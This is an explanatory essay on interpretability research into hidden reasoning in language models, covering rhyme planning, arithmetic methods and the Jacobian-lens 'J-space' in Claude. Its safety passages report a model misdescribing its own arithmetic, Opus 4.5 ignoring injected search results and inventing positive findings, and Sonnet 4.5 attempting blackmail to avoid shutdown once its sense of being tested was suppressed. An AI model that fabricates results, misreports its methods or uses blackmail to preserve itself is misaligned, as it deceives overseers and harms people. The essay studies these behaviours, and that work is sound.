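A model's score on two-step questions is a bad estimate of how often it takes two steps. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A model might answer "Yoko Ono" because writing about the song often mentions her, without first identifying John Lennon. A wrong answer may only mean that the model doesn't know one of the facts. A fair estimate would need questions where the model knows both facts separately and where the starting point and the answer rarely appear together in its training data. Even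 then, researchers would have to look inside the model to confirm that it took the middle step.

Biran and colleagues examined models' internal layers and found that the models identify Lennon in early layers, then his spouse in later ones. They suggest that because the second look-up starts late, the remaining layers may no longer contain the fact it needs. For example, if a model stores the name of Lennon's wife in layer 10 but doesn't identify Lennon until layer 15, it could complete "John Lennon's spouse is" correctly and still fail the longer question.

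Boshi Wang's small transformers had the same difficulty with facts that had not appeared in training as the second step of an inference. According to Lindsey and colleagues, researchers have proposed giving earlier layers access to information from later ones. Writing "John Lennon" before the answer does much the same thing, because it makes the name available to the early layers.

So a wrong answer doesn't show that the model took no hidden step. It may have identified Lennon correctly but failed to find the second fact in its remaining layers. Larger models could have less trouble if they store facts in more places or have more layers left after the first look-up, but neither would guarantee that the second fact is stored in one of those later layers.

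### A rhyme chosen before the line

Haiku completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues traced "rabbit" back to the line break, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected to find improvisation, with the model writing most of the line and then finding a last word that fitted both the rhyme and the meaning.

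Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a different line, ending in "habit". The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features had helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison, and suppressing them changed that part of the line to suit "habit".

Strongly activating the features for a word might make a model output it even without a plan. To check this, the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green" at different tokens. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. The steered lines usually led up to the new ending, though some were strained (a verse about a bot produced "who tried to be helpful and green"). One line steered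 towards "rabbit" ended with "a timid hare", so the feature may represent some of the animal's meaning as well as the word.

The early state steers what the model itself writes. This goes beyond the preparation rewarded by next-token training, which only requires an early state to help predict what a human writer does later. The model also had two candidate endings active at once, and the researchers could switch it from one to the other.

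### How typical is the rabbit?

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their imitation network may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan. Rhyming couplets are also an especially good place to look for planning, because the form fixes where the line ends and leaves only a few words that could end it.

Evidence from other kinds of text is mixed. *Future Lens* (2023) used simple probes on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and found that they could predict two or three tokens ahead from its middle-layer activity. Wyatt and colleagues overstate this result when they cite it as proof that transformers build plans. Most readers could supply the next word after "the Statue of", and probably the one after it, without planning anything. A probe that predicts a later token passes the read-out test, but only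 an intervention can show that the model chooses earlier words to lead to that token.

Lindsey and colleagues also mention a finding that activity at the break between paragraphs contained information about the topics of later paragraphs, and another that a chess-playing network represented good future moves and used them to choose its current one. The chess result is fairly clear evidence of looking ahead, but looking ahead is much more directly useful in chess than in prose.

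There is also evidence against widespread planning. Wilson Wu and colleagues found that in small language models, most useful information about later tokens was a by-product of predicting the next one. Wyatt and colleagues also point out that a model asked how many words its response contains will almost always get the number wrong. To get it right in one attempt, the model would have to settle on a length and keep to it. A model that drafts its answer first can count the words, so this failure is evidence only about planning without a written draft.

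The plan in the couplet covers seven words. A model could plan that far ahead and still begin a short story without a plan for its ending.

### Two routes to 95

Addition is a harder case for the claim that models reason internally, because we know a good method for it. The column addition that children learn works for numbers of any length. Haiku uses a different method. To work out 36 + 59, it combined the rough sizes of the two numbers to get a total near 92. At the same time, it combined the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a total ending in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to identify the answer as 95.

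The exact route depends on what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, such as one that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. These features show that even very simple addition needs a hidden step. Each feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Write *f*(*a*, *b*) for the total when the input numbers are *a* and *b*. If each number makes its own separate contribution to it, then

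*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If the feature adds a separate contribution from each number and is active when the total is positive, both of these totals must be positive. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them must be positive too. The feature would therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't make 5. No feature can go straight from separate numbers to their sum without such mistakes, so the model needs an intermediate step.

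Interventions confirmed that the two routes are largely separate. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit route failed, but the estimate near 92 mostly remained. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The diagram is therefore better for predicting which part of the answer will be wrong than which wrong digit will appear.

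Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15 and carrying the 1 into the tens column. The researchers traced the 95 in this longer exchange and found the same approximate and exact routes as before. Their diagram is incomplete, so it can't rule out some form of carrying, but the model's explanation didn't mention the rough estimate.

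Training on human text teaches a model how people explain addition, while its own way of adding comes from whatever adjustments made its answers more accurate. Next-token prediction doesn't require the model's explanation to match its method, so the two can differ.

### Narrow rules and clock faces

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already argued that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They tested four open models on problems in all four basic operations. In Llama3-8B, the main model they studied, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 middle and late layers were enough for nearly all of its performance on a given operation. They could match 91 per cent of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron, for example, is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and pushes the output towards numbers in that range. For 226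 − 68, it and other neurons that respond to different patterns each give a small push towards 158.

To test whether the rules mattered, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 points on sums where the rule applied, and by less on sums where it didn't. It didn't fall further because other rules still supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from many of the rules that applied to a sum reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number from rules that didn't.

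They also compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had a larger number of relevant rule neurons on average, so the model didn't lack rules for them, but those neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, the rules developed gradually over training, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a more flattering conclusion about some of the same models. They found that the models represent a number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on several circles. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, like clocks with different dials, and they write the whole pattern as

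[*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …] for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Adding two numbers means adding their angles. On the ten-number dial, each step is 36 degrees, so the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. On the hundred-number dial, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95.

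Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses this pattern by giving it an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replacing its activity at that number. Inserting the real activity from the correct problem raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34 points. Inserting only their fitted pattern raised it by 7.21, so the pattern preserved most of the information GPT-J used. A pattern fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. GPT-J moved the patterns for the two numbers to the final position mainly in layers 9 to 14, built the pattern for the total in layers 14 to 18, and turned it into an answer in later layers.

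Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model combines the angles using identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, but they couldn't isolate that calculation. The pattern did worse on other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, it recovered 5.16 points, compared with 7.86 for the real activity, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways as well.

The two accounts overlap. A neuron active for numbers ending in 6 follows the ten-number dial, and one active for even numbers follows the two-number dial. Ameisen and colleagues interpret Haiku's routes as high- and low-precision versions of the clock method. But they also found features for numbers that begin with particular digits, which the dials don't describe. These models probably use dials to represent much of the information and many narrow rules to combine it.

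### Can a set of rules amount to reasoning?

The addition mechanism easily passes the read-out and causal tests. In Llama3-8B, a simple probe recovered the answer accurately from layer 16 onwards, before the model had written anything. The interventions on Haiku changed the expected part of the total.

Haiku's feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active in a surprising range of contexts. One was a list of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. Another was a citation to volume 36 of a journal, when the model had to predict the year. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and adding 36 gives the correct year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 +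 5 helped the model reach 27 without writing the 9. A method that only worked on arithmetic questions wouldn't help with citations, so the model must have learned something more general.

Using a memorised table of digits doesn't count against the model either, since people who add in columns also use one. The table needs only 100 entries, one for each pair of last digits, while a table of every sum of two numbers below 100 would need 10,000. The model combines this small table with an estimate. Block's machine, by contrast, has to store every reply. Ameisen and colleagues call Haiku's method a "graph of heuristics" because some of its rules work on the results of others.

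The mechanism looks weakest on new cases. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of sums of two numbers below 100 right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B got 98 per cent, and all three did worse on larger numbers within that range. A careful person using the column method would get nearly all of these sums right. The rules can handle pairs of numbers the model has never seen together, so they go beyond the crudest mimicry, but their accuracy varies from sum to sum.

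Haiku's method is even harder to use on longer numbers. For a ten-digit sum, the rough estimate would have to be within 5 of a total in the billions. A model would need some way to get the middle digits, such as working through the columns in writing. The method a model needs also depends on how it splits up numbers. The models in both arithmetic studies read each number they were given as a single token, whereas Gemma-2-9B reads each digit separately, so it must have another method for combining the digits.

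## The set of internal word-like representations found in Claude

An attribution graph explains only one answer, and people must first label and group its features by hand. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a quicker way to look for hidden steps, which lists the words that a model's internal activity makes it more likely to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses this method to argue that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report and reason with, alongside much more processing that it can't report. The researchers worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key tests on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

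If these findings are right, many parts of the model use hidden intermediate steps that share a format. That would be evidence that the model has a mechanism that works across many kinds of tasks, rather than a collection of narrow tricks.

### From a small change to a list of words

An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's output step directly to the residual stream from a middle layer, skipping the layers in between. It assumes that a pattern of activity means the same thing in every layer, which is roughly true near the end of a model but not near the beginning. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead measures what activity at a given layer tends to make the model output.

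1. **Measure the effect of a small change.** At layer ℓ and position *t*, calculate how a tiny change to each number in the residual stream would change each number in the final layer's vector, at that position and at every later one. The resulting table is called a Jacobian.
2. **Average the tables.** Do this across positions and across 1,000 prompts that resemble the text used in next-token training.
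3. **Convert the result to words.** Combine the average table with the one that the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary.

In symbols, the average table is

*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, *t′*</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub> over prompts, positions *t*, and positions *t′* ≥ *t*

and the reading for a particular vector *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> is

lens(*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>) = softmax(*W*<sub>U</sub> norm(*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> *h*<sub>ℓ</sub>))

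*W*<sub>U</sub> is the model's scoring table, norm rescales the vector the way the model does before scoring, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The reading is the set of words with the highest probabilities.

Averaging across contexts separates what a pattern stands for from how the model is using it in any one context. Suppose a small change in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three contexts. It also raises the score of "8" by 0.9 in the first context, a question about legs, but not in the other two. The average increase is 0.6 for "spider" and 0.3 for "8", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

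The tuned lens also converts activity in the middle layers into words, but it learns to predict the model's final output from that activity. On questions with a hidden step, it tends to give the answer instead of the step. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains why in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of three responses that Anthropic invited. In a question about legs, activity representing spiders is a good predictor of "8", so a method trained to predict the output will produce "8". The Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off further processing, so it stays closer to what the activity contains at that point.

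### A few words at a time

The J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so combinations of these directions could produce almost any vector. To pick out something more specific, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few directions at once, and only in positive amounts:

*h* ≈ *c*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> + … + *c*<sub>k</sub>*v*<sub>k</sub>, where no *c* is negative

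Each *v* is the direction for one token, and *k* is usually 25 or fewer. The J-space is the set of all points that such a sum can equal. Any internal activity can be split into a J-space part, which is the nearest point in that set, and a remainder.

### Turning a spider into an ant

One of the test prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answered "8". In the middle layers the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To find out whether the model was using it, the researchers exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the residual stream at every position:

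new *h* = *h* + *V*(swapped *c* − *c*)

*V* holds the two directions, and *c* holds the amount of each. If the activity contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap leaves 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The part of the activity at right angles to those two directions stays the same. Swapping "spider" and "ant" changed Claude's top answer from "8" to "6".

This is the same kind of evidence as replacing Texas with California in the Dallas question, because the new content predicts the new answer. The method also worked on a planned rhyme. Claude completed a couplet about a soldier with "the coming fight", and replacing "fight" with "light" internally changed the ending to "the morning light". The planned ending had therefore influenced the word before it, much as "rabbit" had in the 2025 study. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking about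 71 per cent of the way through the layers, followed by 42 a little later and 49 only near the end.

Gurnee and colleagues then tried the swap on 50 two-step factual questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's top choice 54 per cent of the time on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent of the time on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These questions all had a known middle step, so the figures don't measure how often Claude takes hidden steps in ordinary use.

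The swap could also have worked by accident. If the direction for "spider" includes a little of the direction for "8", and "ant" a little of "6", swapping the animals also swaps the answers. To check this, the researchers tried swapping either the middle step or the answers themselves at different depths. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests Claude used the animal before it had worked out the number.

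### Is the rest of the activity doing the work?

A successful swap doesn't show that the J-space is special, since a direction outside it might carry the same concept and work as well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a representation of each middle step without using the lens. For the middle step "China", for example, they averaged the activity across prompts that hinted at China in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the middle steps. They split the result into its J-space part, which held roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, and the remainder. These are the results for 90 two-step questions.

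| What the researchers swapped | New answer came top |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| J-space part of the separate representation | 61% |
| Remainder outside the J-space | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

The last row tests whether the remainder had its effect by putting the new concept back into the J-space at a later layer. It apparently did, because holding the J-space at its original values removed most of the effect. However, this also keeps the original concept in the J-space, so the test has China inside the J-space and France outside it. The J-space nearly always determines the result when the two conflict, but the remainder may still contribute when they agree, as they normally would.

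The contrast was sharper when Claude only had to name something. When asked to think of a sport and name it, Claude changed its answer from soccer to rugby after a swap. Across 14 categories, swapping the J-space part of a concept put the new item among the model's top five answers 59 per cent of the time, while swapping the remainder did so 5 per cent of the time.

### Things Claude computes or recognises but doesn't say

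Claude can also do a calculation in the J-space while writing about something else. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a crooked painting, it copied the sentence, and the lens showed "nine" and then, at deeper layers, "seven". Telling a model to ignore a topic made the topic appear less often than telling it to concentrate on it, but more often than giving no instruction. Nanda was surprised that such instructions work and says he has no good explanation of how they do.

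Some of the hidden content looks like judgement. In one safety test, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. As the model read them, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model then ignored the results in its reply and invented positive findings instead. An auditor who read only the reply would have had little reason to suspect that the model had recognised the results as fake.

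Another test involved a fictional company where an AI assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. Removing the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words cut that figure to 3 per cent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs. Nanda points out that the removal may have stopped the model from writing that it was being tested, and that the absence of that sentence may have changed what it did. So this experiment is weaker evidence of a judgement the model doesn't write down than the spider swap, where the model wrote nothing before the answer.

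### One direction for many questions

If the J-space is a common format, the same swap should work for any question. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. Claude gave China's capital, language and continent, although the edit was identical each time and contained no information about which one the prompt asked for.

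The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and twelve swaps for each question. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 per cent. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53 per cent. But a double-strength edit pushes the activity beyond what the model normally produces, so the lower figure is a better guide to how Claude usually works.

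Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. Countries were the most strongly present and swapped most reliably, while number words were the weakest and swapped poorly. Claude may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, which would fit the specialised addition features in Haiku. It may also represent them in a form that doesn't line up with the words "three" or "seven", in which case the failure is a limitation of the lens. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It does show that one representation can serve several tasks, though in this test that was reliable only for some kinds of concept.

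### Saying which language, and writing in it

Some tasks use information without using its representation in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in an identifiable language and swapped the J-space representation of that language's name for another's across the words of the question. When they swapped Spanish for French, Claude said a Spanish passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the same language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Its answer for the old currency changed from the peseta to the franc.

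But when the task was to continue the passage, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. Results were similar across eight passages. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens at comparable rates during all of these tasks. Like a probe, the lens could show that the word was present but not whether the model was using it, which only the swap revealed. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on the Hugging Face website, interprets the result as two routes for using one fact.

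Character counting shows the contrast even more clearly. To continue text with a fixed line width, a model has to track the length of the current line. Claude broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When Claude was asked how many characters the line had, numbers did appear, and the swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked for the first letter of the count, spelled out, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S".

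So a model can use information without being able to report that it does. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who contributed to the commentaries, connect this with Haiku's mistaken account of how it added two numbers. The connection is plausible, though they acknowledge that researchers haven't yet documented it well. Haiku's rough estimate and its table of last digits could be part of its automatic processing, which would explain why it described the school method instead.

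### What fails when the J-space is removed

The swaps change one concept at a time. To see what the J-space does in general, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept any word among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal wouldn't just stop the model from saying its answer. When they removed directions across the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model's predictions changed much less at most positions in ordinary text.

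| Effect of removal on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none | Multiple-choice exam questions, finding an answer in a passage, sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable, odd one out |
| Scores fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, analogies, decoding a cipher, trivia, summaries, translation, sonnets |
| Scores fell much further without written working than with it | School mathematics problems |

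Gurnee and colleagues conclude that Claude can read and classify text without the J-space but needs it for flexible reasoning. However, in every unaffected task the model chooses from options or finds its answer in the text, while in the badly affected ones it has to produce its own words. The J-lens picks out directions that promote words, including words to be written later, and the researchers protected only the candidates for the next token. Some of the decline in sonnets and translation may therefore come from impaired writing rather than impaired reasoning.

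The mathematics result is more convincing because it compares the same problems answered with and without written working. A model that writes no working has to hold intermediate results internally, such as the 21 and 42 in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Once it has written them down it can read them back, which explains why the removal lowers its score less when it writes out its working. If the removal mainly damaged writing, scores should have fallen more on the solutions with working, because they require many more words.

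Which tasks need the J-space is still hard to predict. Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that don't need it "automatic", but they admit that the label doesn't always match intuition and suggest that independence from the J-space could define the term. That would make the claim that automatic tasks don't use the J-space true by definition. A rule that sorts tasks before anyone tests them would be better.

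### A small structure in the middle layers

At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 word directions are active above chance level. They account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity, so most of what Claude represents is not captured by them. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens produces little that people can interpret. From about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through, the words it produces are often about the topic or the task. After that, they are mostly the words the model is about to write.

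Twenty-five directions amount to fewer than 25 separate thoughts. As Claude read a list of unrelated words, its internal representations included only about six of the words it had read at any one time, and only one or two in any single layer. When the list was 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared after Claude had read the first few, including animals it hadn't reached yet. Claude was probably representing "animals" with many words at once. When the list switched to colours, most of the animals disappeared almost immediately.

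The early layers, which appear empty, are harder to interpret. They may hold only low-level information about the text, or they may hold concepts in a form the lens can't decode, because many layers of processing separate them from the output.

One experiment that didn't depend on the lens did find a change at about the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]" and replaced the country with a mixture of two countries' starting vectors. In early layers, the activity shifted gradually as they changed the proportions. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, it stayed close to the pattern for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

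### Comparison with a theory of consciousness

That sudden commitment interested the researchers because of global workspace theory. Bernard Baars proposed that many specialised processors work separately in the brain, and that we become conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a version based on brain cells, which predicts that information enters the workspace in a sudden, all-or-nothing way they call ignition.

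The J-space has several of the properties the theory describes. It has limited capacity, and Claude can report its contents and use the same contents for different tasks. It also appears to be unusually well connected. In the middle layers, the model's MLPs amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. A small group of attention heads copies these directions between positions. When researchers switched off the 1 per cent of heads that do this best, the rate at which Claude could report a concept they had inserted fell from 54 to 9 per cent, while its next-token predictions changed at only 5 per cent of positions.

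Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark because it provides a version of their theory whose mechanism researchers can test. They are most interested in the fact that the structure emerged in training, without anyone designing it. They proposed several tests from their field. Their main doubt was about ignition, until Anthropic added the experiment with mixed countries. They also list important differences between the brain and a transformer. The brain keeps a thought active by passing signals around in loops, whereas a transformer passes its activity through the layers once for each token. But attention gives the transformer access to everything earlier in the text, which human working memory can't match.

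In their commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, say the evidence is strong that Claude has *some* representations it can report and use flexibly. They are less convinced that these form a unified stream, in which the contents compete for space and influence one another. Some representations might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with fiction, through mechanisms that have little in common. A workspace in the full sense of the theory would also connect separate specialised modules, which Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found.

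The weaker claim is already important for thought-like structure, because a hidden step can be reusable without belonging to a single central system. A unified stream would matter more for longer reasoning, where each step has to take account of several earlier ones. In the sum that went through 21 and 42, one hidden result led to another, but this doesn't show that everything in the J-space interacts this way.

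These results don't settle whether Claude has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the question. Dehaene and Naccache think that once science has explained how conscious information is processed, nothing further will need explaining. But they also think that a system without a body or lasting memories would have a very different sense of self, if it had one. Butlin and colleagues say the results should modestly raise our estimate of how likely language models are to have experiences, but they remain highly uncertain.

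### What a list of words misses

The lens has a direction only for concepts that are single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. A concept with no short name might not appear at all. Gurnee and colleagues have tried extending the method to phrases, but expect it can be improved. They also say they can't make sense of some readings, and they haven't measured how common those are.

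Even a complete list of concepts would leave out how they are related. If the lens showed "dog", "man" and "bite", we wouldn't know who had bitten whom. Reasoning often depends on such relationships, so a model that gets these cases right must represent the relationships somewhere. The J-space as defined here may contain only part of what the model uses.

The method was designed to find words, so the link between the J-space and what Claude can say is partly built in, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. They could not assume that the same directions would carry the middle steps of reasoning. Butlin and colleagues apply a similar caution to the evidence about connections. If a method selects directions for their effect on the output, we should expect those directions to have large effects inside the model, even if they don't belong to one system.

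Nanda suggests why word directions might nevertheless be a good approximation. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it recalls "basketball" even though a question about sport may never follow. Many later calculations might use that concept, so storing it in a standard form is efficient. One common use is to output the word. Training could therefore move the standard form towards the direction that produces "basketball", although the concept and the word remain different.

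Another reason for caution is that Anthropic trained the models, designed the method, ran the experiments and chose the commentators. Dehaene and Naccache discussed the work with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey while it was in progress, and Dehaene used Claude to help with the first draft of their response. None of this makes the results wrong, but outsiders can't inspect Claude's internal activity, so independent tests have to use other models.

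### Replications on open models

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They needed only 25 short prompts to build the lens. Nanda says they replicated the core claims, and he is persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results. The results of the individual experiments were more mixed.

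Swapping concepts only weakly changed Qwen's reports. Instructions to think about something had a moderate effect. The multilingual tests worked, and Qwen's layers fell into bands, though less cleanly than Claude's. The tests on rhyme and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks this could be because of mistakes in the experiment or because Qwen is a weaker model.

The two-step questions are the most relevant to hidden reasoning, but their result was worse than it first looked. Although swapping the middle step changed Qwen's answers, swapping the answer worked better throughout. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model could identify France and then look up its capital. Or it could combine general associations with France and the requirement that the answer be a capital city, and arrive at Paris without a separate step for France. "France" and "Paris" would then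 share much of the same activity, and swapping one would partly swap the other.

Nanda thinks this probably happened in Qwen because the questions were too easy. He doesn't think it explains Claude's results, since swapping the middle step in Claude was more effective than swapping the answer in the layers between the two. That is a good reason to accept the evidence from Claude, but the central finding about hidden steps still lacked a clean independent replication when he wrote.

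In a result not found in the original paper, the same team looked at Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary that express a whole phrase, such as "what does it mean". These appeared in the lens after ambiguous sentences, including puns and lines of poetry. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally recognised the joke, but when the researchers pushed its activity away from those tokens, it gave advice about nutrition. If the result holds, a model may represent both the facts it is using and what it is about to do. The result is preliminary, and removing the tokens instead of pushing against them had little effect.

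Others have built lenses for open models. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the insides of models, shows "spider" appearing when Qwen answers the question about legs. *JLence* rebuilds the method for small Qwen and Gemma models that run on a personal computer, and *jspace lenses* provides lenses for five open models. These tools make the claims easier to check, but a reading that shows the right word passes only the read-out test.

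*J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a negative result. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so either the lens or the model could explain the failure. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether small models have a workspace, and if a model can't answer two-step questions, there may be no middle step to find. A better test would use an open model that reliably answers hard two-step questions without writing out its reasoning, and check whether swapping the middle step takes effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer.

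## Comparing models before and after feedback training

Researchers compare a base model with its post-trained version, using the same measurement and the same prompts, because finding a structure such as the J-space in the finished model doesn't show which kind of training produced it. If the developers saved copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, researchers can repeat the measurement on each one to see when the structure appears.

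Differences between a model before and after feedback training are rarely due to human feedback alone, because production post-training mixes several methods. The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, released a checkpoint after each stage of training: next-token prediction, then example answers, preference training with DPO, and further training on rewards. Someone who compared only the first and last checkpoints couldn't tell what each stage had contributed. Several studies also use "base" for a model that has already learned from example answers. Because those studies start with an assistant, they can measure the effects of further training but can't show how a text predictor became an assistant.

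### The base model already has a J-space

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared a production Claude model with its base model by applying the Jacobian lens to both in the same way. They report that the base model already has a J-space and depends on it, so next-token prediction alone is enough to produce one. They don't know how early in that training the J-space emerges or whether it emerges gradually.

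In one of their tests, they told each model to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about something unrelated, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both models copied the sentence perfectly, and in both the unrelated concept reached the top five words in the lens at some point in nearly every trial. So a model trained only to predict text can represent a concept internally while writing about something else.

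This fits the theoretical argument that training on prediction rewards hidden steps, and it limits how much of the structure can be attributed to feedback. Claude had a common format for concepts before anyone rated its answers. Post-training mostly changed what the model represented in that format, and when.

### Reading the message as the assistant

Gurnee and colleagues tested both models on a prompt in which a user mentions having taken Tylenol and says "all my pain is gone". The dose was either 1,000 mg, which is standard, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose. They read the lens at the word "is", before the user had asked for anything. In the post-trained model, the lens showed "safely", "safe" and "maximum" for the smaller dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the larger one. In the base model, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

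The same pattern appeared in three small sets of prompts. Nine prompts mentioned a bereavement in passing, ten described a hazard that the user hadn't noticed, and seven asked the model to think of an answer but not reveal it yet. The base and post-trained models gave similar replies, and in both the relevant words were near the top of the lens's ranking while they replied. But the post-trained model usually had those words near the top while it was still reading the user's message, and the base model usually didn't.

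The two kinds of training score different things, which may explain the difference. A base model has to predict the user's next word, so it helps to have "pain" and "feels" ready in the middle of the user's sentence. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model, which no longer needs to predict the user, can use the same positions to prepare its reply. The base model could also recognise the danger, but it didn't bring that judgement into the J-space until its turn came.

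The sets are small, and the researchers chose prompts likely to provoke a reaction. They also read the model's internal state without changing it, so the results don't show that the early judgement affects the reply. The base model replies in much the same way without this judgement, so it may make little difference on easy questions like these. It might matter more when a reply depends on several such judgements at once, because a model that began making them only when it started to write would have fewer layers for each.

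### Objections that the model doesn't voice

After post-training, the model also showed signs of tracking its own conduct. When Gurnee and colleagues had Claude play one of 40 characters, such as a demon or a poet, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly in the lens at the start of its turn. Neither word ranked highly when Claude played itself, and neither ever did in the base model on the same transcripts. "Disclaimer" didn't appear in the text, so the lens wasn't just picking up a word the model had read.

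A forced choice produced a sharper contrast. The researchers first asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes on which reasonable people disagree, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then began its answer with the option it had rejected. Right after the words "Option A" or "Option B", the lens showed "BUT" in capitals, much more strongly than in the base model. The word was also much weaker when the forced answer was false, such as a wrong capital city, or misstated someone else's preference.

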